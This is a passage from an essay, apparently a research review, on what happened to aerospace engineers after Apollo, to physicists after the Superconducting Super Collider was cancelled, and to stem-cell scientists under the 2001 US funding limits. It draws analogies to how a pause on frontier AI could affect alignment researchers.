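Employers therefore had reason to worry that aerospace engineers would leave. Green, too, thought their suspicion was "not without foundation", though his evidence is weaker. His firm interviewed 75 unemployed professionals it found through its employees' personal contacts, so there is no response rate. More than half had been out of aerospace for less than a month, so they had had little time to give up on it.

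But the fear that recruits would return to aerospace does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Ware also wrote to the largest non-aerospace employers in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and 175 of the 292 firms he reached (60%) replied. More than half were reluctant to hire aerospace engineers, but only 17% gave the risk of their returning as a reason. A larger share, 39%, thought applicants would do better if they could offer some assurance that they intended to stay. Seven of the 120 firms that answered a question about actual departures said they had lost unusually many former aerospace staff back to the industry.

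Overspecialisation was a more common complaint. Among the engineers, 38% named their lack of experience outside aerospace as an obstacle, and about a third of the firms that answered the relevant question agreed. Green's interviews suggest some engineers underestimated the problem. Of those who knew little about small businesses, 39% thought most aerospace professionals could switch permanently to a small firm outside the industry, compared with only two of the 19 who knew such businesses well.

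### The Space Shuttle and the next generation

The industry's main hope for new civilian space work was the Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable spacecraft. The Aerospace Industries Association's *1970 Annual Report* predicted that the Shuttle would help revitalise the space programme. In 1971, *Time* reported that almost every major aerospace company was bidding for a share of the Shuttle and a planned space station.

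GAO, Green and Ware had finished their work by the end of 1973, too early to count the Apollo engineers who came back to build the Shuttle, which first flew in 1981. Some of those who would return only for a permanent job may have found one there. But the average engineer in Ware's survey was 41 and would have been about 50 by the first flight. By then, some of the know-how behind Apollo's rocket engines had also been lost.

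Students had also noticed the layoffs, and by early 1971 applications to engineering schools had fallen. The number of students in the last two years of engineering degrees had fallen slightly too. Hall saw this as one way the market would correct itself, because fewer graduates would compete for the available jobs. J.G. was more worried, and warned in 1973 that colleges might have to close engineering departments and that the country's technical ability might decline. Both could be right, because a smaller intake helps engineers who are looking for work now but leaves fewer people to hire when funding returns, since an engineer takes at least four years to train. Ware was already recommending research into a possible shortage of aerospace engineers while many were still unemployed.

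### Canada's engineers in 1959

None of these studies reports much emigration. Canada, however, lost some engineers to the United States after its government cancelled the Avro Arrow, a supersonic fighter plane, in February 1959 and the manufacturer laid off about 14,000 people the same day. NASA, then a few months old, urgently needed engineers for Mercury, its first programme to put people into space, and hired about 30 from Avro. James Chamberlin, who had led the Arrow's technical design, went on to manage Gemini, the programme between Mercury and Apollo.

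The engineers who went to NASA are the best-known part of the Arrow story, but they were only about 0.2% of the 14,000 people who lost their jobs. Most of the 14,000 were not engineers, so NASA took a larger share of Avro's design staff, including some of the most senior. Canada would have found these people very hard to replace.

The Canadians could go abroad because a foreign employer wanted their skills when they needed work. American engineers had no such employer in 1970. The only other country trying to land people on the Moon was the Soviet Union, which was not going to recruit from NASA's contractors. Britain had a large aircraft industry, but it shed 9,800 jobs in the year to March 1971, mainly because orders had fallen, according to Hansard (1971), the record of debates in the British Parliament. If the United States alone paused frontier AI, alignment researchers might, like the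 Canadians, find the same work at companies abroad, but a worldwide pause would remove that option.

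## What became of the physicists of the cancelled Superconducting Super Collider?

Avro's engineers could move to NASA because NASA was already hiring for similar work. When Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in October 1993, particle physicists in the United States had no such employer. The nearest equivalent was a proposed European collider that had not yet been approved.

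The SSC was a planned particle accelerator that would have driven two beams of protons in opposite directions around a ring and made them collide, so that physicists could study the particles that came out. The 87-kilometre ring was to run underground around Waxahachie, Texas, and its collisions would have had about 20 times the energy of those in any existing machine. Physicists mainly wanted to find the Higgs boson, a particle that theory linked to the masses of other particles.

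By the time of the cancellation, workers had dug 14.5 miles (23 kilometres) of tunnel. The US government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas another $409 million, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). The project's expected cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to at least $11 billion, and foreign governments had offered very little. Congress provided $640 million to close it down.

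This was an unusual funding shock, because Congress had cancelled the equipment itself, and no private donor was going to buy a collider.

The laboratory in Texas employed about 2,000 people, of whom perhaps a tenth were physicists. Many other physicists, employed by universities or other national laboratories, also worked on the SSC, especially on the huge detectors that would record the collisions. Most graduate students in the field had not worked on the SSC but had expected it to create jobs.

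### Losses before the cancellation

Congress voted on the SSC several times before ending it. *Good-bye to the SSC*, an early 1995 account by the historian Kevles, gives the main votes.

| Date | Chamber | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June 1992 | House | 232–181 to end the project |
| 3 August 1992 | Senate | Voted to continue it |
| 24 June 1993 | House | 280–150 to end it |
| 30 September 1993 | Senate | 57–42 to continue it |
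| 19 October 1993 | House | 282–143 against a bill that would have funded it |

AIP's *It's Over* (1993) reported that, two days after the last vote, negotiators from both chambers agreed to terminate the project. The project's physicists therefore had 16 months' warning.

Recruiting had been difficult even before these votes. Mervis asked in *Supercollider Suffering Birth Pangs* how the laboratory could attract scientists to a project that would produce no results for ten years. Riordan (2016), a physicist and historian, writes in *A bridge too far* that many senior members of the original design group returned to their tenured posts after 1988, while many younger physicists without tenure moved to Texas. He says older physicists saw the Dallas area as an intellectual backwater and were reluctant to uproot their families. Some were also put off by the engineers from the defence industry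 who ran much of the construction. So some physicists stayed away for reasons other than the threat of a cut.

The yearly budget fights made recruitment harder. Physicists told Hoke, in *Erosion Of Congressional Support For Supercollider Frustrates, Angers Nation's High-Energy Physicists*, that weak support in Washington threatened recruitment at every level from students upwards. Some leading early- and mid-career physicists were considering moving to laboratories abroad, such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Senate rescued the project in August 1992, but Veggeberg, in *Renewed SSC Funding Fails To Eliminate Physicists' Concerns*, found physicists already worried about the next year's budget and the many new members that the autumn elections would bring to Congress.

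None of these reports counts the people who left early or turned down a job, but some evidence points against a large early exodus. George Brandenburg, who directed Harvard's high-energy physics laboratory, said afterwards, "The handwriting was on the wall, but I don't think anyone believed it." The Texas laboratory still had at least 150 physicists when the project was cancelled. The votes probably did more to stop people from joining than to drive out those already there.

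A study that began with the collider's staff in October 1993 would miss a physicist who had refused a job there in 1992. A long public argument over whether to pause AI could likewise keep graduates out of alignment research if they doubted that the jobs would last. It could also draw people in by making the subject seem more important.

### The laboratory's own physicists

Between Thanksgiving and Christmas of 1993, the SSC laboratory sent termination notices to nearly 2,000 people. John Peoples, who took charge of the closure, also directed Fermilab, the largest American accelerator laboratory. He said that Fermilab would hire 18 of the SSC's 150 high-energy physicists, although about 120 of its own people would soon retire or leave.

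Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995) reported that the last of the laboratory's 190 physicists with doctorates left in mid-June 1995. That number probably includes accelerator specialists whom the earlier figure of 150 left out. The article also cited an estimate in *Science* (28 October 1994) that about half had found work outside the field, which would be about 95 people.

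Later accounts have repeated this figure, but it is less reliable than it looks. Physics Today called it an estimate, while Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013) called it a survey, and neither explained how *Science* had arrived at it or how many physicists had replied. *Science* published it almost eight months before the last physicists left, so it cannot cover everyone's next job. It is also unclear whether the physicists had left physics altogether, as Scientific American took it to mean, or only particle physics. A physicist who went to work on X-ray sources for chemists would have left particle physics but would still be doing research, so the figure can't show how many physicists left research and how many changed fields.

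Many particle physicists leave the field even in normal times. *Benefits to the U.S. from Physicists Working at Accelerators Overseas* (2013) gives a rule of thumb that half of graduate students go on to postdocs in particle physics, and half of those postdocs eventually find permanent jobs in it. If the 190 had all been postdocs, about half would eventually have left anyway, and the cancellation would mainly have made them leave sooner. If they had all held permanent posts, the cancellation would have caused nearly all of the departures. The staff was probably a mix, since Riordan describes many of those who moved to Texas as young and untenured. Either way, losing half of them within about a year was unusually fast.

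Two careers show how widely the outcomes varied, though they are not a representative sample. Fred Gilman, the laboratory's deputy director and the last physicist to leave, took a named professorship at Carnegie Mellon University. George Yost, a former leader of one of the detector projects, helped manage the laboratory's library until his job ended in April 1995. He then taught himself a programming language so he could look for contract work, and still hoped for a permanent post in physics. Physics Today's remark that the last physicist left "for a new job" therefore does not mean that all 190 had found one.

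Yost and others stayed in Texas. Many who moved lost money on their houses because so many were for sale at once, as some Apollo engineers may have done in Florida. About two dozen Russian physicists at the laboratory were in a worse position, because science in Russia was also short of money, so going home was a poor option. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Working on SSC Face a Dim Future* also described a Lithuanian physicist, Guenakh Mitselmakher, who had given up a well-paid job in Europe two years earlier to bring his family to Waxahachie.

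### A plan to keep a hundred people

In a letter to Texas officials, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a form of bridge funding that would keep as few as 100 well-chosen scientists and engineers who understood the magnets and computers until somebody found a use for the site. This would have cost $20 million to $30 million a year, or 3% to 5% of the money Congress had provided for the closure. The committee warned that the best staff were already leaving and that Texas had only a few months to act.

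The search for a use for the site took much longer. In the autumn of 1994, officials reviewed nine proposals, including one for a superconductor research centre, but had no money for any of them. A separate plan for a cancer treatment centre had $65 million set aside, but in May 1995 the Texas legislature refused to pay the running costs. The last physicist left a few weeks later.

The closure budget could easily have covered 100 salaries for a year or two, but nobody could say what those 100 people would do afterwards. By contrast, the biomedical laboratories that waited for late NIH grants had a particular project to resume. An alignment team would be more like those laboratories during an AI pause with a fixed end date, and more like the SSC staff during an indefinite one.

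### The university groups

By 1991, scientists and engineers at 90 universities and institutes had received more than $100 million for SSC research, according to Kevles. Losing this money hurt professors less than the people who worked for them. For *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*, Hsu visited the groups at Harvard and Tufts four months after the vote. Harvard had lost about half a million dollars. Most of its professors could turn to other projects, since the SSC was one of four in the high-energy laboratory, but the university laid off two engineers and expected to reorganise its technical staff. In the NIH laboratories, too, a second grant protected people, and professors kept their jobs when their staff did not.

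Anthony Mann of Tufts had worked on the SSC full-time. His group had built an assembly line for detector parts and was two and a half weeks from mass production when the project stopped. He planned to run the line for a while on a small scale to prove the design, then move to neutrino astronomy and other work that needed no accelerator. He thought a breakthrough was less likely there, but he did not want to travel constantly to Europe. This is fairly mild redirection by the definitions used for other cases, because much of his training would still have been useful.

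Other university physicists left research. Jim Dunlea, a research associate whose pay at the University of Rochester came from an SSC detector project, was working at the investment company Fidelity by February 1994. He had struggled to explain his skills to employers, and got the job through a consulting firm whose president had been a physicist. *Malcolm Duncan and the New Laws of Physics* (Houghteling, 2001) describes an associate professor in Iowa who became a lawyer. Like Gilman and Yost, these two are only examples.

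### Students and the job market

The effect on students is even harder to measure. The students Hsu met complained mainly that there would be fewer jobs. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the cancellation, quotes a physicist who recalled that universities had cut their hiring in particle physics. The article also reports that another physicist said, a decade after the cancellation, that graduate students were "staying away in droves" while established researchers moved to other subjects.

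Membership figures suggest a slower decline. The American Physical Society's division for accelerator physicists had 361 fewer members in 2013 than in 1993, and its share of the society had fallen from 3.4% to 2.3%. Accelerator physicists design the machines, so their speciality was the most directly affected. But two figures 20 years apart can't show when the fall happened, and people may drop their membership while continuing their work.

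The cancellation also came when physics jobs were already scarce. Kevles dates the shortage from about 1990, when defence cuts and a recession began. Hundreds of young physicists were applying for single teaching posts, and émigrés from the former Soviet Union were competing for the same jobs. Goodstein (1995), in *After Big Crunch*, names IBM and AT&T among the large companies that had lost interest in basic research, and argues that universities were producing far more scientists than all American employers together could hire. A student who gave up physics in 1994 might well have done so even if the SSC had not been cancelled.

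### Did they go to Wall Street?

The best-known claim about the SSC's physicists is that they went into finance. In April 1994, TIME reported that engineers who had lost their jobs at the collider were among the technical people heading for Wall Street. In a letter quoted in KUNC's *Note to Wall Street* (2011), two researchers who objected to the closure of Fermilab's main accelerator, the Tevatron, wrote that many of the physicists left unemployed in 1993 had found jobs on Wall Street, and suggested that the country would have been better off with them smashing protons. Neither account gave the number of people who moved into finance.

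Some physicists did go into finance, including Dunlea, who joined Fidelity in Boston. But many of the people in these stories had never worked for the SSC. An article in The Harvard Crimson (2013) describes two doctoral students in theoretical physics who joined a New York investment bank when the academic job market collapsed. They belong to the much larger group who had hoped for jobs in the field.

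Physicists had also been moving into finance long before the cancellation. Mother Jones (2009) quotes the science writer Dennis Overbye, who dates the move to the late 1970s, when the growth in science spending after Sputnik had tapered off and younger academics already held most of the teaching posts.

By a rough calculation, the laboratory itself could have supplied only a small share of Wall Street's physicists. In CorpWatch's *They Tried to Outsmart Wall Street*, a 2009 press article, an anonymous financial analyst guessed that about a thousand physicists worked there. If half of the laboratory's 190 physicists left the field and all of those went into finance and stayed, they would make up less than a tenth of that thousand. The true share must be much smaller, since people also went to oil companies, law and software.

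To separate the effect of the SSC's cancellation from the general slump using difference-in-differences, researchers would need yearly figures on where particle physicists and physicists in another branch found jobs, and no such series seems to exist. Kunz explains in *A fearlessly creative workforce* that the Department of Energy began surveying where particle physicists went only in 1995, two years after the cancellation. Some institutions left parts of the form blank, and others counted summer students or programmers as physicists. The American Physical Society tracked physics graduates but did not count particle physicists separately. The cancellation probably added some people to those already moving into finance, but the number is unknown.

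### The Large Hadron Collider

The obvious alternative for physicists who wanted to continue the SSC's research was CERN's planned Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would reach about a third of the SSC's energy. The Scientist reported that American physicists turned to it within weeks of the vote. But Brandenburg told Hsu that the Europeans had already largely decided who would do what, which left limited room for newcomers. A Harvard colleague expected the Europeans to ask the United States for about $400 million.

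CERN's governing council gave its final approval for the full-energy LHC in 1996, after the United States and other non-members promised money and equipment. The formal American agreement followed in 1997, four years after Congress cancelled the SSC. The LHC's experimenters announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012, almost 19 years after the cancellation.

Tenured professors could wait that long, but Texas staff whose jobs ended in 1994 could not. Many American particle physicists stayed in the field meanwhile because they could use older equipment. More than 1,000 physicists were still working at the Tevatron when the government decided to close it. Jorge Lopez, a theorist who had looked forward to using the SSC and later joined Shell, worked with one of the Tevatron experiments when it discovered the top quark in 1995. Alignment researchers could likewise keep studying existing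 AI models during a pause, if the rules and the companies allowed it.

By 2013, nearly 1,500 American scientists were working on the LHC's detectors, according to *Benefits to the U.S. from Physicists Working at Accelerators Overseas*. Most worked at American universities and could build parts and analyse data at home, so joining a European project had not generally meant emigrating. Americans were already using CERN in early 1994, when they made up as many as 20% of the physicists there. But that figure is a share and the 2013 figure is a head count, so together they don't establish a trend.

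The 1,500 are also poor evidence that the SSC's people stayed. Most were students or postdocs, and someone who was 30 in 2013 had been about ten when Congress cancelled the collider. The field had recruited a new generation, most of whom would go on to jobs outside basic research. The total would be about the same whether many or few older physicists had moved from the SSC to the LHC.

In *Tunnel Visions* (2015), a history of the project, Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb estimate that building the SSC in Texas rather than beside Fermilab added about $2 billion to the cost, partly because the project had to hire a new staff as well as put up new buildings. CERN had spent decades adding new machines to its existing ones, with experienced people who were used to working together. Riordan thinks a smaller collider at Fermilab would probably have survived. If Congress had cut its budget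 in a bad year, Fermilab's machine builders could have worked on other projects until the money returned, but the staff in Waxahachie had no other projects.

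## Did the 2001 US funding limits drive stem-cell scientists abroad?

When Congress cancelled the SSC, nobody else was going to pay for it. American stem-cell scientists had other options after August 2001, because the federal government had limited only its own spending on their work. Companies, charities and state governments could still fund it, and laboratories in Britain, Israel, Australia and elsewhere were doing similar research. US politicians worried that many of the scientists would move there.

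Human embryonic stem cells come from very early embryos and can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Biologists wanted to study early development with them and hoped eventually to treat diseases such as Parkinson's and type 1 diabetes. A laboratory can keep the cells from one embryo dividing for years, as a stock called a cell line. Starting a new line, known as derivation, normally destroys the embryo, which is why the research was controversial. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin derived the first human lines in 1998. The company Geron paid for the work because Congress had barred federal health money from research that destroyed human embryos.

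### What the policy allowed

President George W. Bush announced the policy on 9 August 2001. It allowed federal agencies to fund research on embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed, but not the derivation of new lines or research on lines derived after the announcement (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012, *Growing Stem Cells*). It placed no limits on private, state or local funding.

It was also the first time federal money had reached the field. By 2005 the government was spending about $24 million a year on human embryonic stem cells, out of roughly $550 million on stem cells of every kind. But scientists had been expecting better terms. In August 2000 the NIH had issued guidelines that would have let them use federal grants on new lines too, as long as private money had paid for the derivation (Levine 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*). The NIH was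 due to review the first applications on 25 April 2001, but it cancelled the meeting a few days before so that the new administration could reconsider the rules.

The older lines were less useful than scientists had hoped. Bush said more than 60 would qualify, but five years later the NIH had approved only 21. Laboratories had grown all of them on mouse cells, which made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments. A study of nine approved lines found they developed serious abnormalities as they aged.

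A scientist with private money could use newer lines, but generally not in a building or with equipment that the NIH had paid for. Anyone with both kinds of funding had to keep two physically separate laboratories. Arnold Kriegstein, who directed the stem-cell institute at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), said in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* that scientists could share facilities if they accounted for every expense. His institute decided that this would be "a nightmare" and raised private money, including $16 million from Ray Dolby, the founder of Dolby Labs.

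A pause that let alignment researchers study only existing AI models would limit their materials in a similar way. If it applied only in the United States, researchers abroad would soon have newer models to study, just as foreign biologists had newer cell lines, but under a worldwide pause no researchers would have newer models.

The limits lasted until 2009, according to *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015). By then several states had begun funding the research.

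| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 August 2001 | Bush limits federal money to existing cell lines |
| November 2004 | California's voters approve Proposition 71, which promises $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years |
| December 2005 | New Jersey makes the first state grants, worth $5 million |
| April 2006 | California makes its first grants, worth $12.1 million, after lawsuits had held up the money |
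| July 2006 | Congress votes to widen federal funding; Bush vetoes the bill |
| 9 March 2009 | President Obama repeals the limits |
| December 2009 | The NIH approves the first newer lines |
| August 2010 | A federal judge blocks the new funding rules |

The Christian Medical Association, an embryo adoption agency and two scientists who worked on adult stem cells brought the 2010 lawsuit. They argued that the new rules broke the law against funding the destruction of embryos, according to *Expand and Regularize Funding for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. An appeals court suspended the judge's order while it considered the case, and overturned the order in April 2011. American scientists therefore spent about a decade unsure what the government would pay for.

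### Roger Pedersen's move to Britain

The best-known emigrant is Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem-cell scientist who left UCSF for the United Kingdom in 2001. Levine points out that Pedersen decided to leave before the policy existed, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported his plans on 17 July, more than three weeks before Bush's speech. One of his main reasons was that political uncertainty threatened his research. By then the NIH had already cancelled its review meeting, and nobody knew whether Bush would forbid federal funding altogether.

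Pedersen's case is therefore evidence that the threat of a restriction can drive a scientist abroad. A study that counted departures from 9 August onwards would leave him out. His case can't show how many others did the same.

### What the scientists said about moving

Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, tried to find out with two surveys. In September and October 2005 he contacted 1,033 stem-cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes, and 365 (35%) gave usable answers. In January 2006 he put similar questions to 3,751 members of two scientific societies, one for biochemists and one for physiologists, whose work was less controversial, and 1,029 (27%) gave usable answers.

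He published the results on job offers in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the main figures, which cover the year before each survey. Heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have received a job offer, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12% of the stem-cell group had offers from both inside and outside the United States, 7.5 times the rate in the other fields.

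These multiples sound dramatic partly because foreign offers were so rare in the other fields. If 12% is 7.5 times the usual rate, the usual rate was under 2%. Levine warned that "too few international offers were reported to draw firm conclusions", as quoted in BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating?*. Universities everywhere also wanted to hire in stem cells, a new and fashionable subject, so these scientists would probably have had more offers than most under any policy. Many people also turn offers down, so these figures don't show how many scientists moved.

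The survey has two further weaknesses as a measure of emigration. It reached only people still working in the United States four years after the policy began, so it missed anyone who had already left. And only about 35% of respondents had ever worked with human embryonic cells. The rest used adult or animal cells, which Bush's policy did not restrict, although many of these respondents expected to use human embryonic cells later.

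When Levine asked about plans, 34% of the heads of stem-cell laboratories thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, against 21% in other fields. Most postdocs and graduate students in both groups expected to move, but 21% of those in stem-cell research said they would prefer to move to another country, against 7% of the others. Levine attributed this to the larger share of foreigners among young stem-cell scientists. That can be only part of the explanation, because 58% of them were born abroad against 46% in the comparison group, and a difference of that size would not normally triple the share who preferred another country. The comparison covers only 148 people, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

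Scientists also had reason to move within the United States. Some states, such as Michigan and Louisiana, had laws restricting embryo research. Working in a restrictive state raised stem-cell laboratory heads' stated likelihood of leaving by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, after allowing for age, tenure and the general tendency of scientists to leave those states. Capitol Weekly reported that the University of Michigan's stem-cell centre had lost several researchers.

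When Levine asked laboratory heads for the single most important factor in choosing a new post, 37% chose the strength of the network of collaborators they would join, and only 15% chose state funding for stem-cell research. A place with many specialists is therefore likely to attract more, and one that loses its two or three leading scientists may struggle to replace them.

### Did American research fall behind?

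Publication records, unlike plans and job offers, can show at least in part whether the limits reduced the amount of research that Americans did. The table compares three ways of using these records. Two of the rows mention RNA interference, a natural process that biologists use to switch genes off. Research on it began to grow rapidly at about the same time as research on human embryonic stem cells, but the government put no special limits on it.

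| Measure | Compared with | Years | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells (Furman and colleagues) | Papers citing 51 early papers on RNA interference | 1996–2007 | US output 35–40% below expectation, with the worst losses in 2001–2003 |
| 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells (Vakili and colleagues) | Papers on other stem cells and on RNA interference | 1999–2010 | US share of 34%, against 29% for other stem cells and 34% for RNA interference |
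| Changes of city by authors of such papers, taken from the addresses they gave | Changes of city by other life scientists | 1998–2008 | A brief, statistically unclear rise in moves abroad in 2003; more moves to California after Proposition 71 |

Furman and colleagues used difference-in-differences. They assumed that a paper building on the early discoveries would cite at least one of the papers that reported them, so they could track later research by counting citing papers. For each year, they compared the number of citing papers from the United States with the number from other countries. They did the same for RNA interference, to account for other countries catching up with American science in general.

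By this measure, US output was about 51% below expectation in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

The fall in 2001 came too early for the policy to have caused much of it. Furman and colleagues estimate that research took six months to a year to appear in print, so most papers published that year reported work that began before Bush's speech. They think uncertainty around the 2000 presidential election may have discouraged scientists, as it seems to have discouraged Pedersen, but they acknowledge that they can't separate this from the policy's effect. Single-year figures are also noisy. US output was low in 1999 and recovered in 2000, though it was not falling steadily before the policy.

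Output at the 25 leading American universities returned almost to the expected level after 2003, but output at other institutions recovered only partly. Rich universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and several of its professors ran separate laboratories for their embryonic work. Scientists elsewhere could keep working on newer cell lines without emigrating by sending their ideas to partners abroad. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell below expectation only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone were affected much more.

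Others might have switched to mouse cells or adult stem cells, which federal grants still covered. This would have been a mild redirection, because the techniques are similar. Furman and colleagues did not follow individuals, but they also measured the American shortfall using other stem-cell research as the comparison instead of RNA interference. The shortfall in 2002 and 2003 was then 36% rather than 59%, and it had disappeared by 2004. If many Americans had moved into the other stem-cell fields, US output there would have risen and the shortfall would have looked larger. Mass redirection therefore seems unlikely, though the two comparison fields also differed in other ways.

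### Why the two publication studies disagree

Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They searched Scopus, a large database of journal articles, and found that the United States produced about the same share of papers on human embryonic stem cells as it did of papers in the two comparison fields.

The studies disagree mostly because they covered different years. In Vakili's data, only 42 of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published by 2010 appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. If Americans had written none of those 42 and 34% of the rest, their share of the total would still have been about 33%. Papers from the later 2000s dominate the total, so even a severe loss in 2002 would barely change it. Furman's data stop in 2007 and include separate figures for the worst years.

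The studies also counted different papers. Furman and colleagues would include a paper on mouse embryos or medical ethics that cited Thomson's discovery, even if it used no human embryonic cells. Vakili and colleagues would miss that paper but would include later work that no longer cited the early papers. They also had no earlier period to compare with, because the field had barely existed before 2001. They had to assume that, without the limits, the United States would have had about the same share of this field as of related fields. Its share might have been larger, because Thomson first derived the cells there.

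The two studies' different rules for crediting joint papers explain little of the difference between their results. Vakili and colleagues counted a paper as American if any author worked in the United States. Furman and colleagues mainly used the corresponding author's location, but they found nearly the same pattern when they switched to the broader rule.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Vakili and colleagues also found that American output lagged at first, and Furman and colleagues found that it largely recovered. Data from the early years alone would have supported a more pessimistic conclusion. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research*, found a significant gap between the United States and other countries after 2002 and warned that the US was falling behind. That was true when they collected their data, but it did not predict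 the rest of the decade well.

### California's $3 billion

The third row of the table is the most direct evidence on whether scientists emigrated. MEDLINE, an index of biomedical papers, records authors' addresses, so scientists' moves can be traced from one paper to the next. Until 2002, among scientists who moved to another city, those who published on human embryonic stem cells were no more likely than other life scientists to go abroad. In 2003 they became more likely to, but the rise soon reversed, and after 2005 they were less likely to than the others. Few of these stem-cell scientists moved in any one year, and the margins of error for the two groups overlap even in 2003. There may have been a small wave of emigration, but these records show no sign of a large one.

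Moves to California followed the opposite pattern. Of the embryonic stem-cell scientists who moved to a new city, about 5% chose California in 2003 and about 12% in 2006. The share later returned to about 7%, which was normal for life scientists. Scientists already in California also became less likely to leave.

Much of this happened before the state had paid out any significant sum. Lawsuits over Proposition 71 stopped California from selling the bonds to finance it, and the first large round of grants, worth $151.5 million, came only in August 2006, after the state treasury had lent the money. Yet Levine found that 34% of the job offers stem-cell scientists reported in 2005 were for posts in California, compared with 11% in other biomedical fields. A credible promise of ten years' funding seems to have attracted people almost immediately. It was not the only attraction, since UCSF had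 hired Kriegstein from Columbia University the year before the vote. Levine told Capitol Weekly that California had helped to prevent emigration because most scientists would rather stay in the country, but said his results did not prove that Proposition 71 was the cause.

State money can't have started the recovery either. Furman and colleagues date the upturn to 2004, and New Jersey made the first state grants in December 2005. Private donors and foreign collaborators must have mattered more early on. State money did affect where in the country the research took place. Vakili and colleagues found that publication trends were similar across the states until about 2007. After that, output rose quickly in the five states that had begun funding the field in 2005 or 2006 and fell in the states that never did.

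### Countries that restricted the research itself

In the United States, money from other sources could fill the gap because the research was still legal. Vakili and colleagues also looked at ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, that restricted the research more tightly, typically by banning some or all of it. Between 1999 and 2010, these countries produced 28% of the world's papers on other stem cells and 25% of those on RNA interference, but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. A general weakness in biology can't explain the difference, because the same countries did well in closely related fields. Sorting countries into permissive and restrictive did take some judgement, because several changed their rules.

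If a government's AI pause only ended public funding for certain alignment experiments, charities and companies might replace the money within a few years, as they did for stem-cell research at Harvard. If the pause banned the experiments, researchers would have to change subject, go abroad or wait, as biologists have done during fixed-term moratoria.

In *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, Moon and Cho (2014) separated papers on deriving new lines from papers on using them. According to Vakili and colleagues, Moon and Cho found that American scientists' performance was about 6% weaker in derivation than in the field overall, while countries with permissive rules did better in derivation than in other embryonic work, especially between 2002 and 2005. Derivation accounted for less than a tenth of the field's papers, so the American weakness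 barely shows in the field's totals.

Bush contributed to this weakness by making new stem-cell lines less valuable, because most American laboratories could no longer use their federal grants to study them. A scientist who raised private money to derive a line would have had far fewer colleagues able to work with it. A withdrawal of federal grants does not fully explain the weakness, since Congress had already barred federal money from derivation and the 2000 guidelines would have kept that rule.

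### Scientists who never entered the field

Uncertainty continued to affect scientists' plans after the repeal. The judge's order stopped NIH funding for embryonic work from late August to early September 2010, according to Georgia Tech, where Levine by then taught. That November, Levine surveyed 370 American stem-cell scientists for *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011). California Healthline's *Survey* reports that 50 of the 370 (14%) were delaying plans for embryonic research, 34 (9%) were moving away from it, and 44 (12%) said the uncertainty was impeding their work. Scientists who felt harmed had more reason to reply, so the true shares may be lower.

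*Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* (2011), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports that more of the scientists said the continuing uncertainty had substantially affected their plans than said the short halt had. Some had put off hiring staff. Alignment teams might do the same if a government kept extending an AI pause a few months at a time.

Publication records omit people whom laboratories decided not to hire. They can also misclassify people who changed fields. A student who started a doctorate in 2001 might have hoped to work on human embryonic stem cells but chosen mouse cells because her supervisor advised her that the federal money was safer. She would never publish a paper on human embryonic cells, so the address records would place her in the comparison group of unaffected scientists. If she left biology, she might not appear in the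 records at all.

The American share of papers could also stay steady while fewer Americans entered the field, if those already in it published more. In Gawrylewski's *Policies stymie stem cell progress*, Lori Knowles, a research fellow at the University of Alberta, raised a similar objection to a 2008 study by Levine. The study ranked 16 countries by number of papers but did not give the number of researchers in each.

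Levine himself had feared in 2006 that the uncertainty might keep young Americans out of the field, and that foreign students who intended to go home would take their places. Laboratories would then be full and productive for several years, and the shortage would appear only when the foreign students left. Testing this would require yearly records of the subjects that new biology doctoral students chose, in the United States and in countries without the limits. None of the stem-cell studies had such records.

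## How did AI researchers respond to the Lighthill report and the first AI winter?

Records of who worked in British AI in the 1970s are even thinner than those for stem-cell research. They are mostly histories and memoirs, and most concern the University of Edinburgh, then one of the few centres of AI research in the world. Several of the best-known departures of researchers came before the mathematician James Lighthill wrote his damning report on AI, or had other causes, although the usual story is that the British government stopped funding the research after the report and the researchers then scattered. People often call the decade after the report the first AI winter, meaning a period in which funders lose confidence in AI.

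### Why the funders wanted a report

In September 1971 Brian Flowers, who chaired the Science Research Council, wrote to Lighthill about a review of AI. The council was the main funder of science at British universities. Lighthill was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge who was famous for his work on fluids but was an outsider to AI. He later reported spending 39 days on the review, at £12.60 a day.

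According to Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, the council invited Lighthill to review the field because it had heard about quarrels among the AI researchers at Edinburgh. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, had started a small AI group there in 1963 and then persuaded the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical scientist Christopher Longuet-Higgins to join him from Cambridge. Howe, who took over Gregory's group after Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, recalls that the three disagreed from the start about what AI was for. Michie wanted to learn how to build intelligent robots, while the other two wanted computer models of the human mind.

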